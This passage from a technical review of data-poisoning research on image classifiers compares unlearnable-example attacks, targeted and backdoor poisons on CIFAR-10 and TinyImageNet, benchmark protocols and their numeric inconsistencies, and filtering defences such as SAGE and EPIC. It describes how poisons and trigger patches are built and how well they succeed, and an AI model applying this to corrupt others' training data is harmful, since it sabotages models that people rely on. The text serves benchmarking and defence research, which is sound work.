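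The predictors sometimes fail. For horses, the attacker's class with the highest success rate needed a longer step than the one with the lowest, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Consistency failed to predict success on TinyImageNet, where gradient matching towards one class succeeded on 65.6% of the most consistent images, 84.4% of the middle ones and 25.0% of the least consistent. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since the dataset has only 500 images per class and the training histories are noisy.

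They conclude that researchers should report success on the hardest targets, because an average over random targets hides how often an attack fails. That is the right measure for an attacker who needs one particular photograph misclassified. An attacker who would accept any of a thousand photographs can choose the easiest, so the low-consistency images are the worst case for the defender. Xu and colleagues therefore advise defenders to protect those images first.

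### Availability attacks and unlearnable examples

An availability attack aims to lower a model's overall accuracy rather than its accuracy on a particular image or group. Against deep networks, such attacks usually alter every training image, which seems unrealistic for an outsider but is practical for someone who owns the data. A social media company, for example, could protect its users' photographs by adding faint noise before publishing them, so that a scraper who trains on them gets a useless model. Researchers often call such images unlearnable examples.

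Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, use an ordinary adversarial attack to lower overall accuracy. They train a network on clean data, keep its weights fixed, and perturb each training image within the bound $\varepsilon$ to raise the network's loss on it, as Clean-Label Backdoor does with its base images. The labels stay correct and no patch is added, so the perturbations alone cause the drop in accuracy. With $\varepsilon = 8$, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the altered CIFAR-10 classified 6.25% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.56% after clean training. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy only to 90.52%.

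Random guessing would give 10% accuracy, so the network must have learned something systematically wrong. If the perturbation gives a dog picture features that networks associate with cats, but the picture keeps the label "dog", the victim's network learns that cat features mean "dog" and then classifies clean cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they perturbed all images of one class towards the same other class, the victim networks confused exactly those pairs of classes. When they relabelled each poison with the class that the original network assigned to it, accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

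Huang and colleagues' earlier method, the original Unlearnable Examples, does the reverse by adding noise that minimises the loss on each training image. The network can then fit the images using the noise and learns little about their content. In the comparison by Fowl and colleagues, ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 19.85% accuracy.

The effect depends on poisoning almost everything. Fowl and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned images and compared the result with training on the clean part alone:

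| Clean share of CIFAR-10 | Clean images only | Clean and poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% |

The poisons were nearly useless to the victim but did almost no harm. The attack therefore succeeds if the goal is to keep a scraper from learning from the protected images, but fails if the goal is to damage the scraper's model. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) also notes that existing availability attacks usually need to poison all of the data.

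Availability attacks are a different test from the attacks in earlier sections, even when the dataset, network and perturbation bound are the same. The attacker can poison all 50,000 training images instead of 500, and researchers measure the drop in clean accuracy, which targeted and backdoor attackers try to avoid. The victim can also detect the problem with a few trusted test images. Low accuracy under full poisoning doesn't show what an attacker could do with 1% of the data.

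### How APBench compares them

Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *APBench*, built a separate benchmark for these attacks. It runs nine attacks on supervised training, two on training without labels, eight defences and four kinds of data augmentation with shared code. In the main test, the attacker poisons all of CIFAR-10, and both the surrogate, where an attack needs one, and the victim are ResNet-18 networks. Clean training gives 94.32%. The table shows the victim's test accuracy for four of the attacks, so a low number means that the attack worked:

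| Attack | No defence | Greyscale images | JPEG compression | UEraser-Max | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable Examples | 20.78% | 92.03% | 80.72% | 93.61% | 82.51% |
| Adversarial poisoning (Fowl and colleagues) | 6.27% | 11.01% | 84.08% | 79.05% | 79.92% |
| Blocks of colour that differ by class | 13.06% | 64.70% | 80.14% | 92.83% | 81.38% |
| One Pixel Shortcut (one changed pixel per image) | 14.69% | 19.88% | 78.48% | 77.99% | 14.95% |

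The undefended result for adversarial poisoning closely matches the one in the original paper. The Hypocritical attack, which also minimises the loss, did less well, leaving the victim model with 70.38% accuracy.

Simple image processing undoes much of the damage, but no single defence is best against every attack. Converting the pictures to greyscale almost completely defeats Unlearnable Examples but has almost no effect on adversarial poisoning. Adversarial training, which allows for small changes to every pixel, fails against the attack that changes one pixel in each picture, probably because that change can be much larger than the bound it trains for. UEraser-Max, which makes several strongly distorted copies of each picture and trains on the one with the highest loss, kept accuracy at or above 77.99% across the nine attacks. Qin and colleagues were testing their own defence, so an independent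 comparison would be useful.

Recovered accuracy can also make a defense look more effective than it is. In experiments by Fowl and colleagues, adversarial training raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on 50,000 images, all poisoned, to 83.01%. Ordinary training on only 5,000 clean images reached about the same accuracy, 82.30%.

Newer attacks try to survive these defences. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) kept CIFAR-10 accuracy between 10.50% and 25.07% under three methods designed to remove such perturbations, while a model trained on clean data stayed above 90% under each method. Strong JPEG compression restored accuracy to 54.56%, compared with roughly 80% against most of the older attacks in APBench. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 28.12% accuracy on an undefended ResNet-18, a weaker result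 than those of the 2021 attacks, but the undefended score matters less than resistance to defences because a scraper who knows about unlearnable examples is unlikely to train without any defence.

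## The "Just How Toxic" benchmark and what it found

APBench compares attacks on a model's overall accuracy. For targeted and backdoor attacks, the usual benchmark is *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, which Schwarzschild and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2021, a year after posting a first version. It provides a fixed set of tasks, networks and limits under which researchers can run any attack and compare its success rate with those of others. It contains no new attack, though lists of poisoning attacks sometimes include it next to Witches' Brew and Bullseye Polytope.

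In "Just How Toxic", Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created CIFAR-10 experiments for Feature Collision, Convex Polytope, Clean-Label Backdoor and Hidden Trigger Backdoor, then changed one condition at a time to see how much each result depended on it. They also defined standard tasks and used them to test these four attacks along with Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew.

### Changing one condition at a time

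Earlier papers often attacked a single pair of classes and reused the same trained networks in every trial. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per experiment. For each trial they drew a random target image, attacker's class and set of base images, and picked one of ten trained networks. The first row of the table gives the success rates in the re-created experiments, and each later row changes something in them:

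| Condition | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-Label Backdoor | Hidden Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-created original experiment | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Normalisation and augmentation, Adam | 42% | 37% | not tested | not tested |
| Normalisation and augmentation, SGD | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (no change) | 80% | 18% |
| Perturbation bound ε = 8 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
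| Network pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Black-box victim | 4% | 16% | 86% (no change) | 2% |
| Target image mirrored | 7% | 40% | not tested | not tested |

All four attacks did well in their own set-ups, which suggests the re-created versions work properly. Each also fell below 20% in at least one other set-up.

The second and third rows cover standard training practices. Normalisation rescales each colour channel to a standard average and spread, and augmentation here means random crops and flips. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the plain batch-by-batch training described at the start, usually with momentum, while Adam also adapts the step size for each weight. For Feature Collision and Convex Polytope, these settings apply to the original training of the network that the victim reuses. With normalisation, augmentation and SGD, the small AlexNet variant used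 for Feature Collision reached 86% test accuracy instead of 74%, and ResNet-18 reached 95% instead of 87%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison. Their results support this only for Convex Polytope, whose success rate fell from 37% with Adam to 12% with SGD. Feature Collision did 9 points better against SGD, but that difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. The two backdoor experiments used SGD from the start, so their drop in success must come from the other changes. Hidden Trigger's network already had normalisation, so only augmentation can explain its drop. Clean-Label Backdoor's fall to 1% is expected, because random crops and flips disable the patch it places in one corner of the image.

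Feature Collision depended heavily on its original conditions. It succeeded in 4% of trials against a ResNet-18, and in 7% once the attacker had to keep every colour value within 8 of its value in the base image. Convex Polytope, which already used a ResNet-18, still reached 80% under that bound. Clean-Label Backdoor's success rate barely dropped when the network changed, but it fell to 10% under the tighter bound. In these experiments, the bound covers the patch as well as the adversarial perturbation.

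The CIFAR-100 row covers transfer learning in the usual sense, where the reused network was trained on different data. Convex Polytope rose to 100%, while the other three attacks became much weaker, including Clean-Label Backdoor, which is meant for from-scratch training.

Clean-Label Backdoor's score is unchanged in the black-box row because its re-created experiment already used different networks for the attacker and the victim. Mirroring the target image stands in for photographing the same object again. A new photograph would normally differ more from the original than a mirror image does, so Schwarzschild and colleagues treat 7% and 40% as upper limits on what the attacks could achieve when the attacker does not know the exact picture. These limits do not apply to poisons built from several views of the object, as in the car experiment with Bullseye Polytope.

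The evidence that the choice of class pair matters is weaker than the paper's wording suggests. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that success rates change dramatically when the class pair is random. Feature Collision succeeded in 80% of trials on the pairs from the original papers and 92% on random pairs. Convex Polytope succeeded in 83% and 88%, a difference of about one standard error. Both attacks did better on random pairs, which goes against the suspicion that the earlier papers had picked easy pairs.

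The success of backdoor attacks also depends on the patch. Hidden Trigger succeeded in 20% of trials with a patch 3 pixels wide, 33% with 5 pixels and 69% with the original 8. Clean-Label Backdoor succeeded in 86% with its usual 3 pixels, 97% with 5 and 100% with 8. The patch's pattern can matter even more than its size. When Schwarzschild and colleagues shrank Hidden Trigger's pattern to 3 by 3 pixels and used it in Clean-Label Backdoor, the success rate fell from 86% to 2%.

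Changing one condition at a time does not show what happens when several change together. Convex Polytope's success rate was 80% with the tighter bound and 100% with the CIFAR-100 network, but 33% in the standard transfer task, which combines these two conditions with augmentation and a larger training set.

### Why one per cent is not a fixed budget

To test whether a budget given as a share of the training set makes experiments comparable, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share at 1% and varied the size of the training set from 500 images to all 50,000. Everything else stayed as in each attack's re-created experiment:

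| Poisons | Training images | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-Label Backdoor | Hidden Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 25 | 2,500 | 67% | 98% | 2% | 43% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 72% | 82% | 4% | 55% |
| 200 | 20,000 | 76% | 76% | 4% | 56% |
| 300 | 30,000 | 72% | 55% | 30% | 59% |
| 400 | 40,000 | 80% | 43% | 68% | 62% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

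With 500 training images, Convex Polytope is the strongest attack and Clean-Label Backdoor the weakest. With 50,000, Clean-Label Backdoor is stronger than Convex Polytope, although the attacker controls 1% of the data in both cases. A comparison at a 1% budget could therefore favor either attack, depending on the size of the training set.

The experiment doesn't show why the attacks respond so differently to training set size, but two things besides the share of poisons change with it. One is the amount of training. With batches of 128 images, the 100 epochs in the Clean-Label Backdoor experiment take 400 steps on 500 images and 39,100 steps on 50,000. A network trained from scratch on a few hundred images also classifies poorly, so it may not learn a link between patch and class that carries over to new images. The other is how easily the victim can fit the data. Convex Polytope needs the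 victim's last layer to fit the poisons, and a linear layer on ResNet-18's 512 features can fit almost any labels for 500 training images but usually not for 50,000.

Fixing the number of poisons instead of the share does not solve the problem. Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the budget in their standard transfer task with a white-box victim, and two of their experiments used the same 250 poisons in training sets of different sizes:

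| Training images | Poisons | Share | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 25 | 1% | 22% | 33% |
| 2,500 | 250 | 10% | 93% | 49% |
| 25,000 | 250 | 1% | 14% | 2% |

For Feature Collision, the percentage of training images poisoned predicts the result reasonably well in this task, since poisoning 1% gave similar results at both training set sizes. For Convex Polytope, neither the percentage nor the number of poisoned images predicts the result. A description of the poisoning budget needs to include both figures and the victim's training schedule.

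Schwarzschild and colleagues describe the gains from larger budgets as almost always small. Feature Collision is a clear exception, with a success rate that rose from 22% with 25 poisons to 59% with 100 and 93% with 250. The last figure has little practical meaning because the 2,500 images include only 250 per class, so the attacker would have altered every image of the attacker's class.

Researchers still have not settled on a common budget. Abad and colleagues found in 2025 that researchers who test backdoor defences often choose the poisoning rate arbitrarily, and that many do not report how well the attack works without a defence.

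### The standard tasks

The benchmark fixes these choices for everyone. The Schwarzschild and colleagues code includes stored lists of target images, attacker's classes and base images, drawn at random once with a fixed seed, so every attack faces the same 100 cases. A trial on CIFAR-10 then runs as follows:

1. The attacker receives the weights of one trained ResNet-18 and makes poisons from the listed base images, with every colour value within 8 of the original.
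2. The victim trains on the data with the poisons included, using normalisation, crops and flips.
3. The trial counts as a success if the victim's network assigns the target image to the attacker's class. For a backdoor, the attacker first adds a patch of 5 by 5 pixels to the target image.

The benchmark scores a backdoor attack on one patched image per trial instead of thousands. The attacker may choose any pattern for the patch.

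There are two versions of the second step:

| | Transfer learning | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| Poisons | 25 | 500 |
| What the victim trains | a new last layer on a frozen CIFAR-100 network | the whole network, from random weights |
| Epochs | 40 | 200 |
| Initial step size | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Victims | ResNet-18 (white-box), VGG11 and MobileNetV2 (black-box) | one ResNet-18, one VGG11 and one MobileNetV2 |

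A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the transfer task's 2,500 images reached 60% test accuracy, compared with 80% for one pretrained on CIFAR-100. Schwarzschild and colleagues limited attacks to 25 poisons, a tenth of a class, partly to save computation and partly because their count of where web images come from suggested that this was already generous to the attacker.

A second set of tasks uses TinyImageNet, and the attacker uses a VGG16. The transfer version splits the classes into two halves, as described earlier. The from-scratch version has a single victim, also a VGG16, and poisons 250 of the 100,000 images, or 0.25%. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable to the CIFAR-10 scores, for which 1% of the images are poisoned.

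Limiting the attacker to a single network matters most for black-box scores. When Schwarzschild and colleagues gave the attacker several surrogate architectures in the transfer task, with 50 poisons, Feature Collision's black-box success rose from 7% to 19.5% and Convex Polytope's from 8% to 22%. With 250 poisons, Feature Collision's rose from 17% to 69%. A low black-box score in the standard task therefore shows that poisons made on one ResNet-18 transfer badly, but an attacker with several surrogate architectures might do much better.

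### The scores

These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 from the paper's main results and, for the separate from-scratch victims, its appendix:

| Attack | Transfer, white-box | Transfer, black-box | Scratch, ResNet-18 | Scratch, MobileNetV2 | Scratch, VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22% | 7% | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
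| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 45% | 25% | 8% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Bullseye Polytope is by far the strongest attack when the victim reuses the attacker's own network, but its success rate falls by nine-tenths when the victim uses another network. Against victims who train from scratch, only Witches' Brew works to any useful degree. Its success rate is 45% in the gray-box setting and 25% and 8% in the black-box setting, while the other attacks reach at most 4% on any network.

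Some of the low scores may not reflect the attacks at all. The networks in the transfer task misclassify many ordinary test images, and the published protocol draws targets at random without mentioning any check that a clean network gets them right. A ResNet-18 with 80.38% accuracy errs on 19.62% of images. With the attacker's class drawn at random from the nine wrong ones, the chance that the network already predicts it is

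$$\frac{19.62\%}{9} \approx 2.2\%$$

The same calculation gives about 2.5% for the two black-box networks, which are slightly less accurate. About two successes in 100 trials would therefore be expected with no attack. Clean-Label Backdoor's 5% in the white-box test is hard to distinguish from that rate, and a patch on the target image can cause further errors by itself.

On TinyImageNet, the order of the two leading attacks from scratch is reversed:

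| Attack | Transfer, white-box | Transfer, black-box | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 32% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues take results like these as a sign that the attacks can't be ranked in a single order. The reversal is weak evidence for this, because the from-scratch test has only 25 trials. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 of them and Witches' Brew in 8, a gap of less than one standard error. But Bullseye Polytope's rise from 3% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 to 44% in this test is much too large to be chance. The dataset, the network and the share of poisons all differ between the two tests, so it is unclear from the scores which of them caused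 the rise.

### How precise a score out of 100 is

Schwarzschild and colleagues publish one standard error with each score, using the formula for independent yes-or-no trials. For 45 successes in 100 trials it gives

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{100}} \approx 0.050$$

or 5 percentage points. A range of about two standard errors on either side covers the true rate in roughly 95% of cases, so Witches' Brew's true success rate on ResNet-18 probably lies between 35% and 55%. An attack that scored 50% in the same benchmark would not be clearly better. To detect a true difference of 5 points at two standard errors would take about 800 trials per attack, each with its own newly trained network.

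The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where it gives an error close to zero. When an attack has fewer than five successes or failures, Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore use a success rate of one half in the formula, which gives ±5 points. This is very cautious, since a standard calculation puts the true rate of an attack that fails in all 100 trials below about 3% with 95% confidence. Even so, the differences among the attacks that scored between 0% and 4% when training from scratch are too small to rank them reliably.

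Using the same 100 cases for every attack makes comparisons more precise than these errors suggest. Suppose that one attack succeeds on 45 cases and another on 55. If the trials were unrelated, the difference of 10 points would have a standard error of 7 and could easily be chance. If the second attack succeeds on all 45 of the first one's cases and on 10 more, the standard error of the difference is only

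$$\frac{\sqrt{10 - 10^2/100}}{100} = 0.03$$

and the improvement is clear. Such a comparison needs the outcome of every single trial, and papers normally publish only the totals.

A fixed public list also has a drawback, because researchers can adjust an attack until it does well on those particular 100 cases. Geiping and colleagues therefore advise others to draw new targets, and more of them if they have the computing power.

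The number of networks is a poor guide to precision when several share the same poisons. In one experiment, Geiping and colleagues trained 80 victims, eight for each of ten poisoned datasets, and measured a success rate of 32.5% with a standard error of 12.27 points. If the 80 results had been independent, the error would have been 5.2 points. Solving the formula for the number of trials gives

$$N = \frac{0.325 \times 0.675}{0.1227^2} \approx 15$$

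so these 80 networks were worth about 15 independent trials. The reason is that some targets are much easier than others, and retraining the victim does not average that out. The benchmark's 100 separate targets avoid this problem. On the other hand, it trains only one victim of each architecture per set of poisons, so a score of 45% could mean that 45 targets always fall and the rest never do, or that every target falls a little less than half of the time.

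### Inconsistencies in the published numbers

The paper contains several figures that do not agree with one another. The most important concern the transfer task, for which the main results and the appendix give different scores for four of the five attacks:

| Attack | White-box, main results | White-box, appendix | Black-box, main results | Black-box, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22% | 16% | 7% | 3.5% |
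| Convex Polytope | 33% | 24% | 7% | 4.5% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 85% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 5% | 3% | 6.5% | 3.5% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 10% | 2% | 9.5% | 4% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues do not explain the difference. The main figures are probably the ones to use, because the appendix's experiment on training-set size repeats the white-box column exactly for 25 poisons and 2,500 images. Bullseye Polytope leads by a wide margin in both versions. The order of the weaker attacks depends on which version is used, and Hidden Trigger drops from 10% to a level that a clean network could reach by accident.

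The paper also gives the wrong average for Hidden Trigger on networks trained from scratch. It reports 2.67%, but the scores on the three networks are 0%, 4% and 1%, which average 1.67%. The averages of the other five attacks are correct. Geiping and colleagues copied the benchmark's figures, including this one, into their own comparison.

Hidden Trigger's baseline is also uncertain. The paper reports 69% for the re-created experiment, but it lists the 51% result with the swapped patch as a drop of 8 points, which implies a baseline of 59%. The appendix also states that the bound of 8 changed nothing because the original experiment already used it, but the main text gives a bound of 16 and the results show a drop of 10 points.

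For Convex Polytope with augmentation and SGD, the text gives 19.09% and the appendix 12%. The discrepancy in the same attack's baseline is larger. The re-created experiment, with 5 poisons among 500 images, succeeds in 88% of trials, but the experiment on training-set size reports 100% for what appears to be the same set-up. The published errors for the second experiment imply about 50 trials. If the true rate were 88%, 50 successes in a row would happen only about once in 600 attempts, so some condition must have differed.

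These discrepancies do not overturn the main findings, because the falls from around 90% to below 20% are far larger than any of them. But anyone claiming that a new attack beats an old one by 5 or 10 points on this benchmark should not rely on the old attack's published score.

### Repeating the benchmark

Geiping and colleagues ran Witches' Brew on the from-scratch task. With one surrogate, they report 45% on ResNet-18, 36% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11, an average of 29.67%. Schwarzschild and colleagues report the same scores for ResNet-18 and VGG11 but 25% for MobileNetV2, for an average of 26%. Neither paper explains the 11-point difference on MobileNetV2, which is about 1.7 standard errors and so could be chance.

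Using more surrogates changes the picture for VGG11:

| Surrogates for Witches' Brew | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.67% |
| Four ResNet-18 | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33.00% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% | 40.67% |

Adding three more networks of the same kind did not improve transfer to VGG11, while the mixed ensemble raised success there from 8% to 35%, a gain of about five standard errors. However, the attacker using the mixed ensemble knows all three victim architectures. The 40.67% is therefore a gray-box score for every victim and is not comparable to averages that include two black-box networks.

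A more recent repetition gives much higher figures. Han and colleagues, who needed working attacks to test their defence SAGE in 2026, followed the benchmark's hyperparameters and evaluation protocol for their targeted attacks. They used 20 trials per setting and also tried larger bounds. Without any defence, the success rates on CIFAR-10 were:

| Attack | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
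| Feature Collision (transfer) | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Bullseye Polytope (transfer) | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Gradient matching (from scratch) | 75% | 95% | 100% |

With 20 trials, each step of 5 points is one trial, so Bullseye Polytope's drop from 100% to 95% is a single failure.

The 75% for gradient matching at a bound of 8 is 30 points above the benchmark's score for Witches' Brew on the same kind of victim. The two set-ups have much in common:

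| | Schwarzschild and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | ResNet-18 from scratch | ResNet-18 from scratch |
| Poisons and bound | 500, ε = 8 | 500, ε = 8 |
| Epochs, batch size, initial step size | 200, 128, 0.1 | 200, 128, 0.1 |
| Clean accuracy | 94.96% (clean training data) | 94.87% (poisoned data) |
| Successes | 45 of 100 | 15 of 20 |

The 75% success rate, from 15 successes in 20 trials, has a standard error of about 10 points and a 95% range of roughly 53% to 89%, which barely overlaps the benchmark's range of 36% to 55%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but Han and colleagues do not discuss it, and the settings that both papers publish do not account for it. Other measurements at this bound and budget are closer to the benchmark, with 35.4% from He and colleagues and 45% to 55% from Geiping and colleagues. For gradient matching at ε = 8, the range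 from 35% to 55% is the better estimate because it comes from more trials. The 75% result is evidence that details outside the usual list of settings can greatly affect the success rate.

Han and colleagues' transfer-learning set-up clearly differs from the benchmark's. They used 500 poisons instead of 25 and an initial step size of 0.1 instead of 0.01. Their undefended networks reached a clean accuracy of about 94.6%, whereas the benchmark's ResNet-18 reaches 80.38% on its 2,500 images. Their scores for Bullseye Polytope (100%, against the benchmark's 85%) and Feature Collision (15%, against 22%) therefore come from a different task. On TinyImageNet, they trained a VGG16 from scratch with 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons, as in the benchmark, and measured a 30% success rate. The difference between their 6 successes in 20 trials and the benchmark's 11 in 25 is well within chance.

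### The leaderboard

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues also published the code, the trained networks and a leaderboard. Anyone adding an attack to the leaderboard must put all 100 poisoned datasets online, so that others can check the score without remaking the poisons. This rule is stricter than most papers follow, and the shared datasets would also allow the case-by-case comparison described above.

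As of June 2026, five years after the conference, the leaderboard was still online but listed only the six attacks from the paper. Sleeper Agent was missing, as were Geiping and colleagues' higher scores for Witches' Brew. The page also listed Feature Collision's black-box score on TinyImageNet as 32%, although it is 2% in both the paper's main results and its appendix, and named the from-scratch victim on that dataset as a VGG11 instead of a VGG16. Nobody appears to be updating the page, and researchers such as Han and colleagues now take the protocol from the paper and publish their scores in their own articles. To find the strongest current attack, a reader has to compare those articles and check the number of poisons, the perturbation bound, the networks and the number of trials in each.

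## How defences are tested against these attacks

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it on CIFAR-10 against the attacks described so far. In these tests, the victim can remove suspicious images, process all images before training, change the training method or repair the trained model.

### Three numbers for one defence

Han and colleagues set three requirements for a defence. The attack should fail, the model should be nearly as accurate as one trained on clean data, and the victim should discard few images. The matching scores are the remaining attack success rate, the clean accuracy and the number of discarded images.

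A good score on one of them means little without the others. According to *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), one defence that examines the frequencies in each picture achieved low attack success on CIFAR-10, but discarded so much data that clean accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. Han and colleagues' results for gradient matching with 500 poisons and $\varepsilon = 16$ show why the count of discarded images matters too. The defences in the table are all filters:

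| Defence | Success rate left | Clean accuracy | Images discarded | Poisons among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 94.86% | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE | 5% | 89.86% | 897 | 480 |
| EPIC | 5% | 87.94% | 20,174 | 60 |
| Deep k-NN | 10% | 90.07% | 225 | 39 |
| Meta-Sift | 40% | 89.52% | 1,000 | 51 |

Attacks succeed equally often against SAGE and EPIC, and accuracy differs by only 2 points, but EPIC removes 40% of CIFAR-10 while SAGE removes less than 2%. Removing so much data barely lowers clean accuracy because CIFAR-10 has thousands of similar pictures per class. In experiments by Fowl and colleagues, training on half of the dataset gave 92.48% accuracy. Accuracy would probably fall more on a dataset with few examples of some classes.

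The last column raises doubts about the experiment. EPIC discarded 20,174 images, of which 60 were poisons, whereas discarding that many at random would have removed about 202. The poisons' share of the remaining data therefore rose from 1% to about 1.5%, yet attack success fell from 95% to 5%. EPIC may have caught the most effective poisons, but that cannot explain why accuracy with Deep k-NN dropped by almost 5 points after 225 images were removed. The defended and undefended victim models probably differed in some other way, although Han and colleagues describe a single training recipe. They could have measured how much protection comes from the filter by discarding 225 random images and training with the same code.

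Even if a defence stops the attack in all 20 trials, the true success rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

### Filtering the training images

Deep k-NN finds each training image's $k$ nearest neighbours in feature space and removes the image if its label differs from the most common label among them. Han and colleagues set $k$ to the number of images per class, which is 5,000 on CIFAR-10. The method suits Feature Collision, whose poisons carry the label "plane" but lie among the frogs in feature space. At $\varepsilon = 16$ it found 85 of 500 Feature Collision poisons and 176 of 500 Bullseye Polytope poisons. It found only 39 gradient matching poisons, possibly because that attack does not need to move the poisons towards the target in feature space.

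Spectral signatures use the way a class's features vary. For each class, the defender computes the mean feature vector $\mu$ and the direction $v$ in which the features vary most, and gives each image the score

$$s_i = \big((\phi(x_i) - \mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

If the poisons share an unusual feature, they can dominate that direction and receive the highest scores. The defender then removes a fixed share of the training images, starting with the highest-scoring. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* sets this share at 15%, so the defender removes 7,500 CIFAR-10 images even if none are poisoned.

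In activation clustering, the defender sorts the features of each class into two clusters and discards the smaller one if the split looks like poisoning. But a clean class can also split in two, for example into planes in the air and planes on the ground.

Souri and colleagues tested spectral signatures and activation clustering against Sleeper Agent, which has a success rate of 85.27% on an undefended ResNet-18. Spectral signatures lowered the attack's success rate to 37.17%, with a clean accuracy of 89.94%. Activation clustering lowered it to 15.17%, but clean accuracy fell to 72.38%.

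How well a filter works also depends on the attack. In tests by Han and colleagues, activation clustering reduced the success rate of Narcissus from 91.2% to 4.3%, but left the small-patch version of Wicked Oddities at 89.2%. More poisons do not necessarily make detection easier. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) reports that clustering caught no poisons when 10% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned. Spectral scores ranked a random poison above a random clean image only 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper does not explain these results.

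During training, EPIC groups images by their gradients and drops those that are isolated from the rest. Against the two feature-space attacks, it discarded about 9,200 images and found between 374 and 481 of the 500 poisons. Against gradient matching, it discarded more than twice as many images and found about 60 poisons, which suggests that the gradients of these poisons do not stand out.

### SAGE: a few verified poisons

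Many defences need a reference set of images known to be clean, often 100 to 10,000. Such a set is hard to keep clean. Han and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that one detector that relies on 100 reference images performs worse than random selection if a single one is poisoned. Their own defence, SAGE, uses 22 verified images, of which 20 are clean (two from each class) and two are poisons.

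The defender first trains a feature network on CIFAR-100 so that images of the same class lie close together. This takes about 30 minutes, and the defender can reuse the network for other datasets. Write $z_i$ for the features of a training image, $g_j$ for the status of verified image $j$ (1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image), and $\text{sim}$ for the cosine similarity. SAGE estimates the probability that image $i$ is a poison as

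$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j \exp(\tau\, \text{sim}(z_i, z_j))\, g_j}{\sum_j \exp(\tau\, \text{sim}(z_i, z_j))}$$

and discards the image if the result is at least 0.5. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the nearest verified images dominate. Suppose $\tau = 13$, close to a value that Han and colleagues report. If a plane has a similarity of 0.8 to both verified poisons, 0.6 to the two clean planes and 0.1 to the other 18 images, then

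$$\hat g = \frac{2e^{10.4}}{2e^{10.4} + 2e^{7.8} + 18e^{1.3}} \approx 0.93$$

and the defender removes it. The 18 images from other classes contribute almost nothing here. They matter for clean frogs or trucks, which would otherwise have nothing similar in the verified set except planes and poisons. When Han and colleagues drew the clean images without balancing the classes, SAGE wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

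On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average in every targeted attack, discarded 769 to 995 images, and reduced attack success to at most 5%. It was less effective against backdoors, reducing success to 13.1% for Narcissus and to between 27.2% and 46.2% for the three versions of Wicked Oddities. Another filter, FLARE, reduced success to between 4.5% and 10.2% on all four backdoors, but its networks reached a clean accuracy of only 46% to 55%, while SAGE's stayed above 92%. On TinyImageNet, SAGE found only about half of the Bullseye Polytope poisons, but attack success still fell from 30% to 10%.

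The method depends on someone finding the two poisons. If 1% of the data is poisoned and inspectors miss 86% of the poisons, as professional annotators did in the study that Han and colleagues cite, they would have to check about

$$\frac{2}{0.01 \times 0.14} \approx 1{,}400$$

images. The same inspectors could also mistake a poison for a clean image. A tenth of the images in the attacker's class are poisons, so if inspection caught nothing, the two "clean" planes would include a poison almost one time in five. Han and colleagues did not test what happens then.

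### Purifying every image

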